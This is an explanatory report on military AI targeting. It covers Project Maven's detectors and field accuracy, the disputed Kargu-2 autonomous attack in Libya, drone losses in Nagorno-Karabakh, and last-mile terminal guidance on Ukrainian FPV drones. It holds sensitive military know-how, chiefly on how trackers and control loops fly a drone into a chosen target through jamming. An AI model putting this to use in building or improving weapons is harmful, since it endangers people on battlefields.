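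A person can check 109 reported objects much more easily than 10,010. Ratches cites tests in which people using such software acquired targets about ten times faster than people alone, and this speed was the main reason the Army persisted with the technology. The software could search quickly while the human threw out its mistakes. But soldiers would switch the software off if it gave enough false alarms, and firing at a false target could reveal their position to the enemy.

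Two American weapons were designed to recognise targets without a person's help. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which American aircraft used in Iraq in 2003, is a bomb that scatters 40 small warheads, each with a heat sensor that triggers it over something like a hot engine. The recognition is crude, but each warhead covers only a small patch of ground beneath the place where the crew dropped the bomb. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was to be a small jet-powered munition that would search a wide area by itself and recognise vehicles from their three-dimensional shape, measured with a laser. The Air Force cancelled it before production, and the reasons are unclear. False alarms would have been a severe problem over such a wide area with nobody to check the detections, but the programme may also have ended for lack of money.

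In *Automatic target recognition*, a textbook for engineers, Schachter (2020) writes that most target recognisers still had a human making the final decision. Schachter complains that researchers had tried almost every available technique, with very few large independent tests to show which worked best.

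## Project Maven and neural networks trained on drone video

By 2017 the Pentagon was collecting far more pictures than its people could look at, the same problem Arthur Lundahl had described at the CIA in 1960. Much of this was video from drones hunting the Islamic State group. Allen (2017) reported that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's output, and that nobody ever looked at most of what the sensors collected. When analysts did review material, they were often just counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

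On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to give some of this work to software. Its first task, under his memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), was to provide software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports that the team would start with 38 classes of objects, and that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

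According to Allen, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a task where occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous. Video analysis met that condition because a person would check what the software found. A false alarm would waste a few seconds of an analyst's time, whereas a missile like Brimstone might attack the wrong vehicle. But Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*.

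### How a detector works

Engineers chose by hand what older target recognisers measured, but a neural-network detector learns what to measure from labelled images. *The Future of Strategic Fires Target Acquisition*, a 2024 article in the US Army's field artillery bulletin, describes the stages of this process.

A black-and-white image is a grid of brightness values. The network's first layer slides a small window, called a filter, across the grid. At each position it multiplies every brightness value by a weight and adds up the results. Here is a made-up example:

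```
Image patch      Weights
10  10  90       -1  0  1
10  10  90       -1  0  1
10  10  90       -1  0  1
```

The sum is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. On an evenly lit patch the sum would be 0, so this filter responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. The network then changes negative results to zero and keeps only the largest result in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid.

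The second layer applies its own filters to those results, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers can respond to larger patterns, such as a row of wheels or a gun barrel. Nobody programs these patterns. The weights start out random, and the network adjusts them during training, using images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. The network guesses, the software calculates the error *L*, and every weight *w* changes slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

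$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the step size. After many thousands of images, the weights reach values that work well for those images and similar ones.

The finished detector takes in a new image and outputs boxes, with a score for each class. Many detectors turn the scores *z* into confidence values with this formula:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a box scores 2 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for background, the confidence values are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, the software reports a tank, but at 0.7 it reports nothing. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but increases missed targets, the same trade-off the Army had measured in older recognisers.

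The confidence values always add up to 1, even if the object is unlike anything in the training images. A value of 0.67 for "tank" means the object looks more like the tanks in those images than like anything else in them, not that two out of three such objects on a battlefield will be tanks.

Neural networks were decades old by 2017 (the CIA had considered one in 1963), but researchers now had millions of labelled photographs from the internet and much faster chips. In 2012 AlexNet, a network built at the University of Toronto, won a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right category about 15% of the time, against 26% for its nearest rival. It classified whole photographs but could not mark where each object was. Networks that could do both were too slow for live video until about 2015, when Joseph Redmon and colleagues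 introduced YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which finds all the objects in an image in a single pass and could process 45 images a second.

These advances made Maven possible, and both came years before ChatGPT. Cukor called the commercial technology of 2017 "stunning". Maven's main job was to adapt it to military video, which took a lot of human work. People had labelled more than 150,000 images by December 2017, and the team wanted a million by the end of January. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, author of the fullest account of the programme, *Project Maven* (2026), told The Wire China that the first labellers were volunteers from the armed forces. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs part of Maven, has since put out a $700 million contract just for labelling.

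### First use and Google's withdrawal

The software was deployed in December 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that it was analysing video from small ScanEagle drones at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. It correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and around 80% of the time after a little over a week. The team had updated the software six times in about eight days, because the training video came from places with less scrub, more buildings and different animals. Allen called the project a "frankly incredible success" and wrote that the analysts using the software praised it strongly.

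Manson's account is less flattering and places the first deployment in Somalia. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) writes that the special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. Manson explains why in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software examined each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object flickered as the object was detected in one frame and lost in the next. It also marked far too many things.

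Maven sent someone who understood drone analysis to work with the troops, and together they adjusted how the software displayed its detections. They considered, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Then, during a live raid, the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong, according to Kraus.

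That doesn't necessarily contradict the 80% reported in 2017. The figures may come from different periods, and they may measure different things. If the software finds eight of the ten vehicles in a scene but also marks nine rocks as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, yet more than half of its detections are wrong.

Google supplied some of the algorithms. According to Manson, Cukor also wanted the company to build a display for the whole system, a sort of Google Earth for war. In 2018 Google's employees learned of the contract and protested. Internal emails leaked that year showed efforts to hide the company's role, Garcia and Katirai note. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped that promise less than seven years later.

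Google's withdrawal affected the software less than the publicity suggested. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The startup Xnor.ai then maintained them until Apple bought the company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon also supplied algorithms. Cukor took the display to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Pentagon business had seemed to be shrinking.

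In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. The Americans could clearly see the man they were following and his car, but they mistook him, an aid worker, for a bomber. A detector that labels people and cars would not have corrected that mistake. One member of the Maven team has argued that Google's resistance led to deaths, writing that the ten would have survived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone video sooner, but there is little reason to think so.

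### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

By the end of 2018 Maven was in use at more than 60 sites. The early software worked with a Navy and Marine Corps program that calculated the map location of marked objects, which analysts had previously done by hand. This brought the software closer to targeting, because it gave a location as well as a label.

In summer 2020, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested an AI targeting system at a base in North Carolina, according to a Bloomberg article excerpted by OODA Loop. Software searched satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent an order to a rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had hit a target that an AI program had found.

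The corps developed the system further into the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026, describes the system's map, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer vision puts yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or launchers that could attack it, and order the strike. Language models were added later, and the US used them in its war with Iran in 2026.

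### How well the software recognises targets

Project Maven has performed much worse in the field than some neural networks have in the laboratory, mainly because conditions in the field kept changing. The Army bulletin cites a network that identified 96.5% of its targets correctly after training on 3,500 images of armoured cars, tanks, aircraft and other objects. Another network, from China's National University of Defense Technology, averaged 75% on six types of military object.

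Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software failed to recognise tanks, and it couldn't recognise objects in snow. It also couldn't tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, so it couldn't be used to assess damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and had the contractors retrain their algorithms, after which the scores gradually recovered.

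Ratches and colleagues had found the same weakness in 1997, when recognisers did badly on anything missing from their sample images. Neural networks made it easier to fix, because engineers could retrain them on new images instead of working out new rules. But an army may not have those images in the first days of a war, when it most needs the software.

Press reports in early 2024 gave the best-known comparison with people. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, and the software did so about 60% of the time, falling below 30% in snow. The software's error rate was therefore two and a half times as high. These are the main figures:

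| When and where | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First days of use, December 2017 | About 60% of objects correct | Government Executive |
| Just over a week into use | About 80% of objects correct | Government Executive |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10–30% | The Wire China |
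| Tanks, reported in 2024 | Software about 60%, soldiers 84% | Press reports |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the tests involved different objects, places and measures. The percentages for correct identification don't show how many false alarms the software raised. Manson reports that the Maven team struggled for years to test its algorithms, partly because nobody had measured how well people did the same job. Maven staff also argued that comparing software with people on a single picture ignored the software's ability to search areas that no human team had time to cover.

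In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and the resulting software could recognise a Chinese destroyer well enough for a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But a splash of seawater on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt its tracking, and Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. The Pentagon also had big problems installing the algorithms on commercially built drones, whose makers thought their own vision software was good enough. Most of Maven's work had been for computers on the ground, which received the drones' video.

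### What the software and people did in real strikes

Ukraine was the system's first big test. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid suggesting that Americans were picking targets. Each gave the time, elevation and approximate location of something Ukraine might want to hit. Kraus reports that the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Those numbers don't show how many targets Ukraine attacked or destroyed.

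The software helped with searching and detecting, though its recognition was poor at first. Americans checked the results and decided what to send, and Ukrainians decided what to attack. The rockets Ukraine fired from American HIMARS launchers used GPS guidance, not Maven's vision software. Manson told Hendrix that the algorithms still weren't good enough but that the Smart System as a whole was very helpful. This suggests much of its value came from getting satellite images and other intelligence quickly to the people who needed them.

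In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a rare public account of the software's part in American strikes. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats", she told Bloomberg. Its article *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reports that algorithms helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. According to the article, as excerpted by OODA Loop, the software had also located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

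The software's role in the strikes is uncertain. They were retaliation for an attack on an American base in Jordan, so people had already decided whom to punish, and the targets were at just seven facilities. The Iraqi government said the strikes had hit its security forces and civilian sites, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Public information doesn't show whether the software contributed to that. A detector can identify a truck in a picture, but not whether it belongs to a militia or to the Iraqi army.

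A person still had to approve each attack, so the Smart System was not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. But Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that software was replacing people at three of the six points where they had been involved in targeting, and turning them into supervisors at another. One officer described approving the algorithm's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

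### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20 people. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

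The comparison is between a 2003 wartime cell, which faced a real enemy and had to account for real civilians, and the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which moved from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco doesn't explain what "performance" measured, because the system is still in use and the details are sensitive. It might be the number of targets processed, the time per target or something else. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a summary by Probasco's research centre, calls it "artillery firing efficiency", which covers much less than a targeting cell does in a war.

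The figure of 20 also leaves out many of the people who made the system work. At least 21 companies helped to develop it, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during the exercises. Others had labelled the images and trained the algorithms. It isn't clear how many such support staff the figure of 2,000 included.

Even if the saving is real, computer vision may not account for most of it. Before the Smart System, soldiers moved information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Cukor told an interviewer in 2026 that analysts had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By those rough figures, software that did all the analysis instantly would save only 3% of the time, while software that halved the time spent gathering data would save almost half. Much of that gathering is a job for databases and shared maps rather than computer vision.

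Vision software can also search images that nobody would otherwise have looked at, which doesn't show up as time saved. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. That estimate is anonymous, comes from an agency that helps run Maven, and credits vision with the whole increase, though the shared map and faster approvals were part of the same system.

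Soldiers using the system didn't always trust the vision software either. Probasco reports that they switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, and once worked with the developers to improve one that had got worse in changing weather. The Army's plans may not leave enough time and attention for this. Its leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If a cell of 20 shared the work equally, with one person per decision, each person would have 72 seconds to decide.

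## Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

In 2020, a few months before American soldiers tested AI targeting on a decommissioned tank, a Turkish drone in Libya supposedly hunted and killed soldiers with no human involved. Newspapers later reported this as the first killing by a robot. That autumn, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed hundreds of Armenian tanks, guns and trucks in Nagorno-Karabakh. The evidence that drones had a large effect is far stronger for Nagorno-Karabakh, where pilots on the ground flew the drones that did most of the damage.

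### What the UN experts wrote about the Kargu-2

In April 2019 General Khalifa Haftar's forces attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-recognised Government of National Accord. By the end of the year neither side was gaining much ground. Turkey then sent the government frigates, air-defence missiles, jammers, howitzers, drones and military advisers, in breach of a UN arms embargo. The government went on the offensive on 27 March 2020 and had pushed Haftar's forces away from the city by early June.

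The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the embargo, covered the campaign in six paragraphs of its 548-page report (S/2021/229). It wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It also said that drones and autonomous weapons harassed the retreating units and worked well together against their Pantsir air-defence vehicles.

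The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone with a warhead, which dives into its target. Its maker is STM, a Turkish state-owned company.

The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the convoys, and larger piloted drones could have carried out all the attacks. "Programmed" describes how the weapons were set up. The panel does not describe any case of a Kargu-2 finding and attacking a target without an operator, and it gives no place, time or victim.

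The panel's description of the programming is also ambiguous. A drone that needs no data link might search for a vehicle by itself, or it might only keep flying towards a truck its pilot had already selected. The word "find" suggests searching, and a drone that searched and attacked on its own would be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. But the panel didn't explain the phrase, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

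The passage cites annex 30, a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2 from a series documenting which weapons reached Libya. The panel's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as a Turkish delivery identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The annex therefore supports the claim that Turkey supplied the drone, which was the panel's main concern, but not any claim about how the drone behaved in an attack.

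One footnote gives the sources for the whole account of the campaign: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The sentence about programming has no source of its own, although the next sentence, about jamming, does. The panel documented the shipment of Turkish arms to Tripoli on the cargo ship *Bana* much more thoroughly, with written testimony from three of the crew, photographs of howitzers on board and a fuel receipt from the port.

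### How newspapers reported a first killing

The passage attracted wide attention only in late May 2021, after articles by David Hambling and Zachary Kallenborn. Kallenborn, a drone researcher, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known use of an AI-based autonomous weapon to kill.

Other writers were less careful with the "if". Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) kept it, but said the UN experts implied that soldiers had probably died. Military Africa (2021) reported that the drone had "hunted down" and killed a human target without instructions. National Public Radio (NPR) seems to have softened its headline. The web address of its story on Connecticut Public (2021) still contains the words "first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone", but KPBS carries the same story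 as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*. The story notes that the panel did not explicitly report any deaths.

The claim that Kargu-2 drones killed people in Libya comes largely from a misreading. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* cites the panel's phrase "significant casualties" as a sign that they had. But the panel wrote "These suffered significant casualties" straight after mentioning the Pantsir vehicles, and said this was so even when crews used them "in a passive electro-optical role" to avoid jamming. That role means tracking aircraft by camera with the radar off, so "these" must be the Pantsirs. Crews may well have died in them, but the sentence does not show that a Kargu-2 killed anyone.

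The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also changed the meaning of the panel's sentence when quoting it. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* replaces the words "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal" with an ellipsis, so the quotation reads as if autonomous weapons had definitely made the attacks. The usual date of March 2020 is also a guess, since the panel wrote only that the attacks came after the offensive began.

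Several specialists questioned why this was news. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that armies had used loitering munitions for some time and asked whether this one had hurt anyone, KPBS reported. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, said the panel had left it unclear whether an operator was flying the drone. He added that Haftar's troops were also under fire from howitzers and long-range rockets, so the casualties would be hard to attribute to any one weapon.

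*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints a Verge article in which Kallenborn explains why the Kargu-2 still worried him. Older loitering munitions such as the Harpy home in on radar signals, which a child walking down the street doesn't emit, but software that recognises people in camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. This is a good reason to care about the Kargu-2, but it isn't evidence that one attacked autonomously in Libya.

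### STM's account of the software

STM advertised the Kargu-2 as having "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform", for use against stationary or moving vehicles and people. After the press reports, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked by itself. In an interview with Nikkei Asia, quoted by The EurAsian Times (2021), he said that "autonomous technologies are advancing so fast, but we are not there yet". He said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before impact, and that the drone's autonomous functions were limited to navigation and to telling humans, animals and vehicles apart.

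On this account the software detects, classifies and helps to steer, and a person chooses. That would make the Kargu-2 semi-autonomous.

Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the story. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as admitting that Turkey could field the capability, but saying that its forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never attacked a target they had not identified with certainty. He also said that humans controlled navigation to the target, while Güleryüz had listed navigation among the autonomous functions. The two may have meant different things, perhaps that the drone flies itself while someone watches. Their statements still don't give a clear technical description.

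Turkey had reasons to downplay the capability in 2021, when a UN panel had just found the country in breach of an embargo. STM later had reasons to emphasize it, and in May 2022 the company was promoting the drone's ability to attack without specific commands, according to Editorji's *This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command*. After a military exercise in 2026, STM (2026) announced the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by a swarm of 20 Kargus.

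People may have had a larger role in these swarms than "fully autonomous" suggests. Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye's first live-ammunition swarm UAV test* describes an earlier test in which one operator controlled the swarm. The drones flew to the area by themselves, split into groups for three targets, and attacked together on a single command. If a person picked the three targets, the swarm was semi-autonomous too. STM says its software can also detect and rank targets, so the drones may have done more of the choosing. Either way, a swarm test in 2026 is poor evidence of what the drone's software did in Libya in 2020.

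### The evidence that could have settled it

The French analysis *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative*, published by Theatrum Belli, explains that fighting and the Covid pandemic kept the panel's investigators largely out of Libya, so they relied mainly on testimony and social media. It argues that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could state that they were flying entirely without human control.

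Even intercepts might not have been enough, because radio silence during the final dive would fit both a drone that had chosen its own target and one that had lost its link after its pilot chose the target. To tell them apart, investigators would need the launch settings and the drone's record of when it locked on to a target, or an honest account from the operator. Bystander video would not help because, as Kallenborn told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". To show that the drone had killed someone, investigators would also need to match a body or a wrecked vehicle to the remains of a Kargu-2 at a known place and time. Nobody seems to have published any of this evidence.

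In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn acknowledged that nobody knew whether the operators had used the autonomous mode against people. The UN declined to comment, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The first documented deaths from a drone that chose its own targets came years later, from a Russian drone in Ukraine.

Lawyers have therefore had to discuss the case as a possibility. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a commentary from the US Military Academy at West Point, refers to a "possible use" of autonomous weapons and notes that the panel did not say for certain that they had killed people. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, remarks on how little technical detail the panel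 gave and raises the possibility that programming a drone in advance is a form of human control.

The legal answer depends heavily on the missing facts. In August 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects their users cannot adequately predict (statement reprinted in Rešlová). It recommended limits on the targets, area and duration of use of other autonomous weapons. A Kargu-2 that attacked anything its software labelled "person" would fall under the proposed ban. It might also attack someone who was surrendering, whom the laws of war protect, because the label would fit them too. The proposals would not apply to a Kargu-2 that hit a truck its pilot had selected.

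### What destroyed Armenia's equipment

Nagorno-Karabakh was a region of Azerbaijan that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and fought for 44 days, until Russia brokered a truce that required Armenia to give up much of the territory.

CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* reports that Azerbaijan had bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 only in 2020, possibly as late as June. The TB2 is a propeller-driven aircraft with a high-definition camera and small laser-guided munitions. Azerbaijan also had several Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harop, which it had bought earlier.

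Armenia's losses are unusually well documented. Oryx (2020), an independent team that catalogues military equipment from photographs and videos, counted 1,676 vehicles, guns and other items that Armenia lost, of which 844 were destroyed and 796 captured. It counted 243 for Azerbaijan. For many of the destroyed items, it also names the weapon responsible. These are the figures for four kinds of Armenian equipment, added up from its entries, which differ by one or two from its own totals:

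| Destroyed equipment | Total | TB2 | Loitering munitions | Spike missiles | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 144 | 85 | 13 | 23 | 23 |
| Rocket launchers | 75 | 61 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Air-defence missile systems | 33 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Radars | 14 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

TB2s account for about three-fifths of the tanks, including two that other weapons also hit, and four-fifths of the rocket launchers. The Spike, an Israeli anti-tank missile, can home in on the image of a target its crew has chosen, much like the Javelin, so some older computer vision was probably used in this war too.

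A pilot on the ground flew the TB2. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) describes a pilot sitting in an office, calmly searching the terrain for targets, who could swap with someone fresh when tired. People searched for, recognised and chose the targets, though software may have helped keep the camera on a moving vehicle.

Less is known about the loitering munitions. These weapons find their targets either by detecting enemy radar or with cameras, according to researchers at Utrecht University. The Harop, a descendant of the Harpy, can do both, and an operator can steer it using its video. Public accounts don't establish which method its crews used in each attack, and Oryx doesn't separate the Harop from Azerbaijan's other loitering munitions.

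Hecht describes an attack in which a drone watched a Tor, Armenia's most modern short-range air-defence system, until it folded its antenna and drove into a garage, and then several loitering munitions hit it. With the Tor's radar off, the munitions had no signal to home in on, so someone must have directed them there. Loitering munitions destroyed half the radars on Oryx's list, and their attacks on working radars could have been autonomous. But those attacks, like the Harpy's, would not have needed computer vision.

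The photographs probably exaggerate the TB2's share. Azerbaijan's defence ministry published most of the videos, and these showed only successful strikes. TB2s filmed most of the videos, including some in which a loitering munition hit the target, so Hecht warns that the TB2 may sometimes have only observed the strike. The two sides' losses are also hard to compare, because Armenia had far fewer drones to film its successes.

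### Why the drones were so effective

Armenia had very little that could shoot down a TB2. Hecht explains that Armenia's Strela-10 and Osa missiles had a shorter range against a drone of that size than the TB2's munitions, which could hit targets up to eight kilometres away. The larger Kub, Krug and S-300 systems were designed for bigger, faster aircraft and could hardly detect it. Only the Tor was a real threat, and Armenia had about six for the whole mountainous region. CSIS reports that Russian-made jammers disrupted Azerbaijan's drones, but for only four days.

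According to a former Armenian commander in The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*, Azerbaijan destroyed half of Armenia's air-defence equipment and 40% of its artillery on the first morning. Azerbaijan also sent An-2 biplanes, a 1940s design, over the front by remote control so that Armenian batteries would reveal their positions. Oryx lists eleven that the Armenians destroyed.

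In the Libyan war, the same type of drone did badly and then well within a few months. In 2019 Haftar's Pantsirs "easily destroyed" the Libyan government's TB2s in the air, according to the UN panel. In 2020 the TB2s harried his retreating army. By then Turkey had brought in air defences, jammers, experienced advisers and people to intercept enemy signals. The panel mentions no change to the TB2's software.

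Surveillance and artillery account for part of the effect in Nagorno-Karabakh too. CSIS found that Azerbaijan's drones both attacked targets and located them for its guns and aircraft, and judged the combination more important than any single weapon. Hecht calculates that 38% of the photographed drone strikes hit artillery, 28% hit trucks, and 22% hit tanks and other armoured vehicles. Most of these targets were behind the front line, supporting the soldiers whom Azerbaijan's infantry had to defeat.

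CSIS and Hecht disagree about concealment. CSIS saw both sides' vehicles in the open, badly camouflaged and packed close together. Hecht doubts that hiding and spacing vehicles better would have saved the Armenians, because the land offers little cover and some videos show drones finding vehicles in small woods or under camouflage nets. But the videos don't show how often hiding worked, because Azerbaijan could not publish footage of vehicles its drones had failed to find.

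Azerbaijan still had to fight hard on the ground, even with its drones. Its first ground attacks failed, and at least 2,900 of its soldiers died, compared with almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing. Hecht counts 563 confirmed drone kills, about 13 a day, and estimates that the true figure might be 22 a day. Soldiers captured 796 items, nearly half of Armenia's recorded losses.

Oryx's *A Monument of Victory* (2021) makes a stronger claim, that without the TB2 Armenia would probably still hold Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya's government might have fallen. Turan's *The 44-Day War in Nagorno-Karabakh* notes that other writers credit Azerbaijan's larger and better-equipped army, or the Turkish advisers. Hecht partly agrees with Oryx. He accepts that Azerbaijan could not have done so well without drones, but denies that they won the war alone. Oryx's photographs can't show what would have happened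 without the TB2.

Hecht also argues that an air force like Israel's or America's, flying ordinary aircraft with bigger bombs, would have done at least as well against the same defences. Azerbaijan could not afford such an air force. The TB2 gave it cheap aircraft that could stay over the battlefield for hours and be shot down without losing a pilot. These were large gains for a country with a small air force, and they did not require software that could recognise a tank.

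## Last-mile guidance on Ukrainian drones

Azerbaijan's pilots faced serious jamming for only four days in 2020. In Ukraine both armies jam around the clock, and most of the drones are much smaller than a TB2 and fly much lower. An FPV pilot, who steers by the drone's video, needs a working radio link until impact. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, and last-mile guidance lets the drone finish the attack without it.

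### What goes wrong before impact

CSIS's March 2025 study describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers drown out the pilot's signal within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position, while bigger equipment with its own generators covers much larger areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. David Hambling, one of the first journalists to draw attention to the Kargu-2, reported that jamming brings down at least half of all FPV drones before they reach their targets. Euromaidan Press covers his article in *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*.

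A drone can lose contact with its pilot even without jamming, because hills and buildings block the signal. A drone that drops behind a row of houses to hit a truck may lose contact seconds before it arrives.

Delay is another problem. CSIS puts it at two to three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres. That must be a bad case, because nobody could fly an FPV drone by hand for long with such a lag. But even a fifth of a second matters, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than five metres in that time.

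FPV drones are also hard to fly. Unlike the Chinese-made Mavic, they don't steady themselves, so the pilot has to control tilt, turn and power all the time. Moving targets make this harder. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 14 seconds to close the last 200 metres to a truck driving away at 50, but less than five seconds if the truck is coming towards it at the same speed.

Sources disagree on how often unaided pilots succeed. Front-line operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50%. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units succeed 30 to 50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, in a report The Christian Science Monitor carried as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. Last-mile guidance looks much more impressive if the CSIS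 figures are right, because most unaided missions then start from a lower success rate.

### How the software holds on to a target

CSIS describes one of the most widely used systems, the VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target, with help from an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen. When the pilot locks on to one, the software takes over and flies the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course, for example towards a thinly armoured part of a tank.

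The VGI-9 also has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction without using the camera. Pilots use it to cross a jammed stretch and take control again on the other side. CSIS writes that this feature alone makes success significantly more likely.

After the pilot locks on, a tracker finds the chosen object in each new frame, many times a second. The simplest trackers save the patch of the picture around the point the pilot selected, then look for the most similar patch in the next frame, close to where the last one was. This is like DSMAC's method, but with a small picture of the target instead of a map of the ground. The tracker has to keep updating the saved patch because the target looks bigger and changes shape as the drone gets closer.

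A control loop then steers the drone to keep the object in the middle of the picture. If the truck moves right in the picture, the drone turns right. A drone that pointed straight at a vehicle crossing its path would trail behind it, so better software aims ahead of the vehicle, as a human pilot does.

Neither the tracker nor the control loop needs to know what the object is. If the pilot had selected a haystack, the software would fly the drone into the haystack in the same way. These are the steps, with the ones that depend on recognition:

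| Step | Usually done by | Does it need recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target and identify it | Pilot | Yes, but the pilot supplies it |
| Select it on the screen | Pilot | Yes, but the pilot supplies it |
| Follow it from frame to frame | Tracker | No |
| Steer towards it | Control loop | No |
| Find it again after losing it | Detector, if the drone has one | Yes |

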